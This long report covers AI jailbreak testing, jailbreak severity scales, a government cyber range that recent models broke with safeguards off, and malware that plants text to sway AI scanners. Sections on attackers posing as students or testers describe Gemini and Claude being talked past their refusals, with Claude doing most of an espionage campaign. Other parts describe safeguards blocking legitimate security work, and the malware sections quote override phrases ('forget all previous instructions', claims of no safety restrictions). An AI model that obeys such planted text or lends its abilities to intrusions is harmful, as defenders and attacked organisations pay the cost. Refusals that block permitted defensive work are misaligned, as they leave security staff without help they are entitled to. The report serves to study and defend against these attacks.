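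The choice of attacks matters more, because every attack was a fixed prompt and FAR.AI left out methods that revise a prompt based on the model's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that those methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard therefore gives strong evidence that two models were weak, but much less evidence that the other two were secure. The dollar figures are most useful for comparing models, since an attacker without FAR.AI's software would have different costs.

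The July results do not cover the four models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7. A new version can resist jailbreaks better in one area and worse in another. For example, Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

Rankings in a separate index from the security vendor F5 can change quickly. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models, and in August it placed Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its table. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31. F5 and FAR.AI use different attacks, so F5's scores cannot be used to update FAR.AI's prices, but they are a good reason not to assume that SpaceXAI's newest model is as weak as the one FAR.AI tested.

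### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how much harm each one makes possible. Developers and governments have had no agreed way to describe that harm, and this has already had consequences. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak that worked only narrowly. In July 2026, after access was restored, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, partly so that companies and officials could discuss such findings in the same terms.

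The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, followed in November with Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

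- **Capability gain:** what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that the attacker could not do before.
- **Capability scope:** how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily other people can find and reproduce it.

Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling limits the rating of a jailbreak that anyone can find and use but that does little harm because it provides only what a free scanning tool does. The floor prevents a low rating for a jailbreak that unlocks something very dangerous but that few people can reproduce.

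Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same four factors and illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's output would be essentially the same both times, so the rating depends on what else is available to attackers.

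Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that gets a model to write working attack code for newly announced flaws in one company's remote-access software. The work normally takes a specialist several days. An assessor might reasonably score the prompt as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | It saves experts days of work, but they could do the work without it |
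| Capability scope | 1 | It works on one company's product |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | Anyone who has the prompt can paste it in |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | The researcher has told only the developer |

If somebody posts the prompt on a forum, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the other scores don't change. If a free model later writes the same attack code without a jailbreak, capability gain drops to 0, which lowers the overall rating. Another assessor might give the original prompt 3 for capability gain, because days matter when companies are rushing to install a fix.

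Such disagreements are a reason to treat the framework as a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will try it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. In Anthropic's version, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for instance when the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

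FAR.AI's results cover only part of the framework. The search cost roughly measures ease of discovery, and the 75% rule gives some indication of scope. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker anything new. Judging capability gain requires knowing what the model can do once it complies.

### What the newest models can do without safeguards

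The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence on this in December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on its machines. Unlike earlier AISI tests, Zero Energy had no planted route for the model to find. Each model started with no login details and a computer that could reach the network. It had to recover the hash (a scrambled stored form) of the research section's main administrator password.

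AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

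AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured capability and not what a paying customer can obtain. A misconfigured router also made the network easier to attack than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services from the start, like an attacker who had already got inside. No security staff watched for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and had no security updates from September 2026 onwards.

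In other ways, the test may understate the danger. AISI believes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He rejected the conclusion that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

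Whether a model could do this unnoticed is much less certain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On tasks that involved evading detection, it averaged 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The perfect scores on Zero Energy don't measure this ability, because no defenders were on watch.

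OpenAI has concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers set such thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches them. When a model can break into a network for $168, most of the difficulty an attacker faces comes from those safeguards.

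FAR.AI's prices do not measure that difficulty. Its test used chat messages, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no tools. To repeat Zero Energy on a real network, an attacker would have to keep the model complying for many hours, and the developer's monitoring systems would have millions of tokens in which to detect the attack. That is probably harder than obtaining one harmful answer. But many individual steps of an intrusion look like ordinary administration or authorised testing, and attackers have exploited this.

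### Attackers posing as students and testers

Several documented attackers got past a model's refusals by lying about who they were. In one case, described in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025, an attacker linked to China asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking exercise, and Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system. The attacker used the same excuse in later requests.

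The other example involved an Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater. Its members posed as students working on a final university project or a paper, and Gemini helped them develop malware, including a server for controlling infected machines. While asking for help with a script, the group pasted in the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used those details to disrupt the wider operation. It also disabled accounts and used what it learned to improve Gemini's safeguards.

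Anthropic reported a more ambitious case the same month, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers, whom Anthropic believes to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each seemed harmless. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

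Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Timm and colleagues cite the case as evidence that states already use models for attacks. Account monitoring stopped the attack after the model's refusals had failed to, but too late for some targets. Companies can publish only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to describe, so the three cases do not show how often such pretexts succeed. The companies have also since replaced the models involved.

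### Layered safeguards and the work they refuse

Developers of hosted models, which customers use through the developer's own servers, add other safeguards to safety training. Input classifiers, usually separate models, check requests, and output classifiers check replies before users receive them. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations and limit who can use the riskiest functions. Some also monitor the model's hidden reasoning or its internal activity while it writes.

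The layers are useful because they examine different things. An encoded request may get past an input classifier, but the model's reasoning or internal activity can still reveal the subject. If three layers each independently missed 10% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. Real layers are less independent, since a disguise that fools one text classifier may well fool another. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend combining text filters with monitors of reasoning and internal activity. They attribute the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

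Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own test, an early version of its input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The set of prompts was fixed, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the classifiers.

Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
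|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, hiding code from antivirus software, extracting stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until better identity controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
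| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic acknowledges that the activities in the high-risk category are part of security professionals' daily work. It accepts mistaken blocks in the two lower categories as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more attacks that resemble ordinary work, but also more of the ordinary work. Even without it, the models in the defenders' competition discussed earlier refused about one legitimate request in eight.

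Refusals can hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok or Gemini, which is why FAR.AI argues that safety depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards. An analyst whose employer has approved only one supplier may have no alternative, and can't use the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection without breaking that supplier's rules.

Access programmes try to ease this problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI told reporters that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and that users need separate vetting for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk work on Claude Fable 5 until it can better ensure that only people it trusts have access.

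A false claim to be a student or an authorised tester is much less useful when the developer asks for proof. But independent researchers and small companies may struggle to provide it, and a criminal could steal or buy access to a verified account. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, and someone misusing an account with wider permissions can do more damage before the developer reacts.

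### Why these layers do not bind open-weight models

Nearly all these protections run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only its safety training, with no outside classifier, account check or monitoring team. They can also get around its refusals or train them away, as described earlier.

FAR.AI relied on this freedom to build its own test. A jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote candidate harmful requests and the sample answers used to write the grading rubrics. The researchers then used three other open-weight models to rate the more technical requests, because commercial models often refused.

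How much hosted safeguards protect the public therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. F5 Labs found in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored only 46.58 on security. Low security scores affect defenders too. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a December 2026 comparison of resistance to prompt injection found that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon. A company that runs an open-weight model itself has to add the missing layers of protection.

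AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. On that basis, according to Help Net Security, Haigh expects models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's to become freely available during 2027. Attackers could then use those models without a jailbreak, and jailbreaking Astra for the same abilities would add little to what they could already do. Haigh advises organisations to use the time before then to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security fixes within hours instead of days, and review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

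## How does malware address the model that analyses it?

Since January 2025, some malware authors have put sentences in their files for language models to read. Many are comments, which are notes in source code that a computer skips when it runs the program. Others are strings that the program stores but never uses. These sentences do nothing to the victim's machine and can have an effect only when a defender's software extracts the file's text and puts it in a model's prompt.

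Malware authors often encrypt the strings in a program, but text addressed to a model has to stay readable. Capable models can also read some encoded text, as the encoded jailbreaks described earlier show. Fetterman's claim that defenders can always detect such text because it must be readable is therefore slightly too strong (*Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, 2026, a study from Cisco's threat research group Talos). In the cases below, though, researchers could read the text as soon as they looked.

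Attackers have tried four approaches: claiming that the file is harmless, imitating the analysis tool's error messages, provoking a refusal and filling the context window.

### Claims that the file is harmless

Fetterman identifies FRUITSHELL, from January 2025, as the first malware of this kind. It is a simple script in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, and it opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it. Its author named the variables after fruit and used a two-line comment at the top to tell AI tools that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though nothing in the script does.

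The comment contains an instruction and a false statement. A model could ignore the instruction, analyse the malware and still repeat the false statement in its summary.

In November 2025, Google reported that it had seen FRUITSHELL used in operations and that the code was publicly available. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. The original author may therefore have meant to test AI tools, while other people used the script for real intrusions. Nobody has publicly named a product on which the claim about prime numbers worked.

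In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program that its author had apparently named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as a prototype or an isolated component. The program checks whether it is running on an analyst's virtual machine, looks for the user's private login key and sets up a connection to the Tor anonymity network. But it only prints the collected data to the screen, and it prepares resources that it never uses.

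The Skynet malware contains an order to forget all previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply that no malware was found. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis instead of giving the dictated reply. The researchers thought the wording was clumsy and could only guess at the author's motive, which might have been practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Check Point's Eli Smadja called the malware naive but expected attackers' methods to improve. The test covered one clumsy prompt and two strong models, so its result may not hold for better wording or for the cheaper models that a company might use to scan files in bulk.

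The security company Koi found a similar claim in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. A package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 imitated the name and documentation of a popular tool for checking code. It contained no checking rules, and when a developer installed it, it sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Version 1.2.1 also contained an unused string with an instruction to forget everything and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested.

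Koi's scanner, which the company trains to look for such text, flagged the package because of the string. Koi said it did not know whether the string had fooled any other tool. There is a simpler explanation for the package's survival, which does not require any model to have made a mistake. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but the vulnerability databases did not extend the warning to later versions, and npm removed none of them. The package had almost 17,000 downloads by the time Koi wrote about it.

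In March 2026, Cloudflare found attempts to manipulate the language models it uses to detect abusive Workers, the small programs it hosts on its network. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes scripts containing notices to AI that presented malicious code as safe. The attackers' target is known in this case, whereas in the other cases researchers had to infer from the text alone that the attacker expected a model to read it. The report calls the scripts attempts, and Cloudflare then ran its own experiment to measure how often such notices work.

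### Fabricated error messages

An attacker can also stop an analysis without arguing that the file is safe. In early June 2026, an update to XProtect, the malware scanner built into Macs, led researchers at the security company SentinelOne to a Mac program that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the messaging service Telegram to make the program run commands, collect browser data and copy the keychain, the file where a Mac stores passwords.

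SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned group. It bases this mainly on the XProtect rules that detect the program and a related sample, because it had already linked both rule families to North Korean activity.

The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of 38 invented system messages. Some are reports that an access token has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that operations have failed repeatedly. Others are false warnings about security flaws. According to SentinelLABS, the messages are meant to make an AI agent abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

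This might work because the agent's model receives both the suspicious file's strings and any genuine error messages as text. The analysis software usually adds markers to show where the untrusted file contents begin and end. macOS.Gaslight includes imitations of these markers among its messages. If the model mistakes one for the end of the file, the next line appears to come from the analysis software.

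The attack can succeed without the agent disobeying anyone, because stopping and reporting an error would be correct if its disk really were full. The attack exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. But the attacker normally cannot see the system, so he has to guess what its genuine messages look like, and a poor imitation might make the file more suspicious.

SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and did not report testing the messages on a model. No static engine on VirusTotal had flagged the file when the company published its findings in late June. This isn't evidence that the messages worked, because static engines don't interpret sentences.

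### Forbidden topics that provoke a refusal

The Hades campaign, also from June 2026, used the safeguards to avoid detection. Attackers published malicious versions of packages on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Many of the packages were genuine research tools for biology and genetics, and others had names that imitated popular packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware stole credentials for code repositories, cloud services and AI tools, and could use stolen access to publish more infected packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counted 60 malicious releases of 37 packages on PyPI. The wider campaign also included 411 on npm.

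The main malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions. According to Tom's Hardware, the comment told the model it had no safety restrictions and then asked for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers wanted the model to refuse this request and never reach the malicious code underneath.

StepSecurity (2026), another company that analysed the campaign, describes the planted text as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Six packages appear in both companies' lists with the same version numbers, so the accounts do not differ simply because the companies examined different files. The comment may have served both purposes, using fake instructions to obtain a clean verdict and a forbidden topic to provoke a refusal. A defender would have to look for false "clean" reports if the model followed the instructions and for missing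 reports if it refused.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, analysed a related npm sample for the software company JFrog. That file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. An attack of this kind proceeds in five steps:

1. An automated scanner puts the file in a prompt and asks a model whether it is dangerous.
2. A safeguard, often an input or output classifier, detects the forbidden topic.
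3. The safeguard blocks the reply, or cuts it off partway, and returns a refusal.
4. The scanner searches the reply for a warning and finds none.
5. The scanner treats the missing warning as a pass and lets the file through.

Steps 2 and 3 are what the model's developer intended, since a chatbot should decline to help build a weapon. The scanner's builder made the serious mistake, in step 5. If the scanner blocks a package only when the reply contains the word "malicious", a refusal lets the package through because it doesn't contain that word. A scanner that released packages only after an explicit "benign" would hold the same file.

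ESET, whose own case appears below, classes this trick as a simple form of prompt injection. The label fits only loosely, because a classifier that blocks the prompt has detected a forbidden topic that was present, rather than treating the comment as an instruction. Cohen notes that a safeguard that examines the whole prompt reacts wherever the text is. Putting the text at the top matters mainly when an agent reads a file in order, because the agent may stop before it reaches any code.

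Cohen's team tested the first three steps by giving the same file to several AI systems. Claude's safeguard blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the programming interface (API) and in the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini's safeguard blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the whole file and reported the planted text and the disguised code.

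In the blocked cases, the researchers could watch some replies as they formed. The model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, when the safeguard replaced its answer with a refusal. So the model could analyse the file, but the scanner would never have received the result. The outcome could also depend on the interface, as it did for Gemini, so a company that tests a model in a chat window may misjudge how it will behave in an automated scanner.

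This was a small test of one file, and Cohen warns that the results will change as developers adjust their safeguards. He reports no run without the planted text. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate malware analysis, so the code itself could have contributed to some of the refusals. The team tested general-purpose AI systems, so the results support steps 1 to 3 but don't show that any commercial scanner makes the mistake in step 5.

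Socket likewise expects the trick to work only on weak systems that give a model the start of a file without clearly isolating it as untrusted. It notes that ordinary detection rules, which don't depend on a model's answer, still work on the Hades file.

According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from Shai-Hulud, the earlier worm from which this campaign descends, contained a special string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. A weapons request can affect more models, because most developers of hosted models train their models to refuse such requests or filter them out.

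The comment in the Hades package was meant to keep a model from examining the code, but the malware also tried to get AI coding assistants to run it. StepSecurity found that Hades searched infected computers for the configuration files of 14 assistants and planted instructions or commands there. These could start the malware again when a developer opened the project with an assistant.

By September, UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that attacks Ukrainian targets, was using the refusal trick. ESET, a Slovak security company, named the technique and describes it in *GuardBreaker* (2026). Early in an attack on a target in Ukraine, the group used a script to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 uses to deliver further malware. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon.

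ESET infers that the group expected its target to use AI in its defences. The inference is reasonable because the group's other recent malware looked for IDA and Wireshark, two programs that analysts commonly use. ESET does not report that the Ukrainian target had a scanner based on a language model, or that the comment stopped one.

### Filling the context window

In June 2026, Socket reported an npm package that combined several of these methods. It contained prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safeguards, disguised JavaScript and a great deal of padding. According to ESET, the package's main file repeated a short phrase of agreement, of the kind chatbots often use, tens of thousands of times before the malicious script.

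The repetition was meant to use up the model's context window. If the phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 copies take up 200,000 tokens, which would leave no room for the code in a model with a 200,000-token window. A model with a million-token window would still have 800,000 tokens left, so the same package could defeat one scanner and only make another slower and more expensive to run.

The outcome also depends on how the scanner handles a file that is too long. If it keeps only the beginning, the model receives only the repeated phrase. If it splits the file and checks each piece, the model eventually receives the malicious script. If the request fails, the scanner gets no answer and may make the same mistake as after a refusal.

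An ordinary program can easily notice tens of thousands of identical phrases. An attacker can make the padding less obvious by using code from a legitimate library, and Cloudflare found that very large files padded this way were a serious problem for the models it tested. Socket presents the npm package as a test of AI scanners. The package's author may have been trying several methods to see which worked, but there is no public record of a scanner that failed.

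ESET also suggests methods that it does not report finding in real malware. For example, attackers could present malicious code as confidential data, or steer an agent towards an action that needs human approval and exploit the delay. An agent often calls other programs to unpack or deobfuscate a file. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese summary of ESET's article, adds the more serious possibility that an attacker could hijack those calls to run or spread the malware.

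### How one comment spread

Talos has traced how attackers copy this kind of text from one another. It uses CAIRN, an open-source tool that looks for signs of AI use in malware, such as embedded prompts, the addresses of AI services and text aimed at AI scanners. CAIRN works from file metadata, so researchers do not have to download or run the malware (Help Net Security, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026). It sorts files into three tiers: those that only contain AI-related strings, those in which a combination of signs suggests that the AI component works, and confirmed malware families.

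Talos used this method to collect 84 samples, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, that contain text meant to influence automated analysis. It sorted them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

Talos also found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts. They appeared within 15 months of FRUITSHELL's first upload to VirusTotal, and Fetterman attributes them to at least four actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL. Some are simple, but one belongs to ROZESHELL, a more advanced collection of scripts.

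Identical wording is good evidence of copying, since several people are unlikely to invent the same false story about prime numbers. It also suggests that the copiers made very little effort, because they could have written a cover story to match their own code, which would be harder for a model to dismiss.

Help Net Security reports that Talos traced a text, meant to suppress analysis by an AI tool, to a named instructor who teaches authorised attack testing. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. This is probably the FRUITSHELL comment, although the article doesn't name it. If so, its history resembles that of many hacking tools, which began as demonstrations or test software before criminals adopted them.

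Eighty-four samples is very few, given that VirusTotal alone would receive more than a billion over the same 19 months at its usual daily rate. The 84 are a minimum, because a search for known kinds of wording can miss new ones, and some malware never reaches a public collection. The count is not enough to estimate what share of malware contains such text or how quickly that share is growing.

### Why planted text shows intent but not effect

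A comment addressed to an AI scanner is good evidence that somebody hoped to influence one, because it has no other function in the program. To show that the comment worked, researchers would have to give the same scanner the same file with and without it, several times each because a model's answers vary, and compare the verdicts. Talos and Cloudflare have run experiments of this general kind, and Fetterman reports that even the best techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs. None of the incidents above comes with such a comparison for a product that was protecting a real target.

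A malicious file that goes undetected doesn't show that its messages to a model worked, because it might have gone undetected without them. The npm package that Koi found stayed online after an earlier version had been identified as malicious, and the VirusTotal engines that missed macOS.Gaslight could not have interpreted its messages.

Copying is also weak evidence that the comment works. Adding two lines to a script takes almost no effort, and an attacker who can't see a company's private scanner may never learn whether they helped. The attacker can keep using the comment in case it works, and doing so is a disadvantage only if defenders search for the text, as Koi and Talos do.

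The public record could also understate the effect. Researchers can describe only the files they find, and in Koi's case the planted text exposed the package. If a comment ever got its file past every scanner that read it, the file might have gone unnoticed. On the other hand, several of the companies that publish these cases sell tools for detecting them and benefit from the publicity. Koi's article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its product.

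Check Point could not tell whether Skynet's author was serious, and FRUITSHELL may have begun as a tool for authorised testing. The intent behind GuardBreaker is clearer, because a known group put the comment in a script that it used against a real target.

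## How often does planted text change an AI analyst's verdict?

In malware experiments published in 2026, planted text changed from none to almost nine in ten of a model's verdicts. The result depends on the model, on whether the text is an instruction or a plausible false claim, and on whether a lower severity rating counts as a successful attack.

### Safety notices in 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare ran its experiment after finding scripts on its network that contained notices to AI reviewers. One script repeated them in several languages over thousands of lines. In the experiment, described in its *Threat report* (April 2026), Cloudflare added similar notices to 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were for phishing, 35 were for proxies or tunnelling, and the rest hosted files or streamed content abusively.

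In a preliminary round, the researchers put the notices in a single block and showed the models only a short excerpt of each script. This made detection more likely for most of the cheaper models. In the more realistic main experiment, software scattered up to 1,000 comments through each script, and the models received as much of the script as their context windows allowed. The researchers made 23 variants of each script, some in languages other than English, and asked seven models whether each one was malicious or benign. The whole experiment took 18,400 calls. Cloudflare does not name the models but describes three as frontier models and four as faster and cheaper.

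| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments substantially lowered the detection rate of only one model, the first of the cheaper ones. Its rate fell from 90% to 67%, so it missed 33 of every 100 malicious scripts instead of 10. It had been the best of the seven models, but with the comments it was no better than most of the others.

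The other changes at 20 comments were much smaller, and five of the seven models detected at least as many scripts as they did without comments. With 100 scripts, a three-point difference is only three scripts, which could easily be chance. Average detection across the seven models was 68.0% without comments and 67.4% with 20.

The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure how often the models raised false alarms. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. This matters most for the model that reached 91% with 1,000 comments, because it might also reject a harmless script whose developer left a note for AI reviewers.

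### Why a few comments work better than a thousand

A comment that describes a script as safe gives a model both the claim itself and evidence that somebody wanted an automated reviewer to accept it, which is unusual in honest code. A model can easily accept a single notice, since an overcautious developer might have written it. Repeating the notice 1,000 times adds no information about what the script does, but it makes an honest explanation much less likely.

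Cloudflare grouped the verdicts by how much of the file the comments took up. The average detection rate was 67.3% with no comments and 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% between 1% and 10%, and to about 99% above 25%. Cloudflare calls the lowest range a "bypass zone". It calls the highest a "fingerprint zone" because the comments themselves identify the file as malicious.

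These averages probably exaggerate both effects, because the comments' share of a file depends on the file's size as well as the number of comments. For example, 20 comments totaling 10 kilobytes would make up a sixth of the file if added to a 50-kilobyte script, but only about 0.3% if added to a 3-megabyte script. The group below 1% therefore probably contains a disproportionate number of very large scripts, which the models usually missed anyway.

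Without any comments, the models detected 17.6% of scripts larger than 3 megabytes and about 91% of the others. These very large scripts made up a third of the collection. If they accounted for just over half of a group's verdicts, the group would average 53.3% even if comments had no effect. The group above 25% has the opposite bias because it must consist mostly of small scripts, and the models detected 94% of scripts under 100 kilobytes without comments.

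Comparing the same scripts with and without comments avoids this problem. For scripts over 3 megabytes, adding 20 comments reduced detection from 17.6% to 12.3%. For scripts under 100 kilobytes, the same number of comments raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0%. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had originally, and the average detection rate rose to 74.6%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a lot of planted text exposes an attacker. The evidence that a little helps the attacker comes mainly from one model and from files that were already hard to judge.

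The language of the comments also affected detection. One model detected 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% with 1,000 Russian ones, although the code was identical. Cloudflare attributes such differences to the models' stereotypes about code in certain languages. The evidence is uneven, however. Cloudflare describes another model as biased against Chinese and Arabic, but with 1,000 comments it detected 69% of scripts in the Chinese version and 67% in the Arabic one, compared with 68% in the English one.

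At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left invalid replies out of the averages for each share of the file. A scanner that treats a missing warning as a pass, as described in the previous section, would let those scripts through.

Cloudflare's totals are also too high for the seven models in its table. Seven models judging 23 variants of 100 scripts would need 16,100 calls, but the reported total is 18,400, which matches eight models. The averages include 789 valid verdicts on scripts without comments, though seven models could supply only 700. The pooled figures may therefore include a model missing from the table or some repeated calls. This doesn't affect the results for individual models, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between the averages.

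### Hiding the code in a very large file

File size affected detection far more than the content of the comments did. Models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes, about 70% of those between 500 kilobytes and 3 megabytes, and 12% to 18% of those above 3 megabytes. At baseline, models missed 33 of every 100 scripts, and about 27 of those 33 were in the largest size group. Many scripts were large because they bundled ordinary software libraries with a few lines of malicious code.

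There are two possible reasons. One is that the model never received the malicious lines. No model in the experiment could take in more than 2.8 megabytes, so the researchers had to shorten every script above 3 megabytes and may have cut those lines, in which case "benign" was a reasonable answer for what remained. The other is dilution, where the malicious lines are in the prompt but have little influence on the verdict because harmless code surrounds them. Cloudflare says both happened, and gives the example of models missing code that sent stolen data out through Telegram.

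Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation. The cheaper model that started at 90% had the smallest limit of the seven, at 376 kilobytes. If its score covers all 100 scripts, it must have caught at least 23 of the 33 largest ones after receiving no more than an eighth of each. Perhaps that part contained enough clues. The model may also have tended to label any large, incomplete script malicious, which a test without harmless files could not distinguish from skill.

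### Talos's test runs

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman concludes that planted text is easy to add but works inconsistently.

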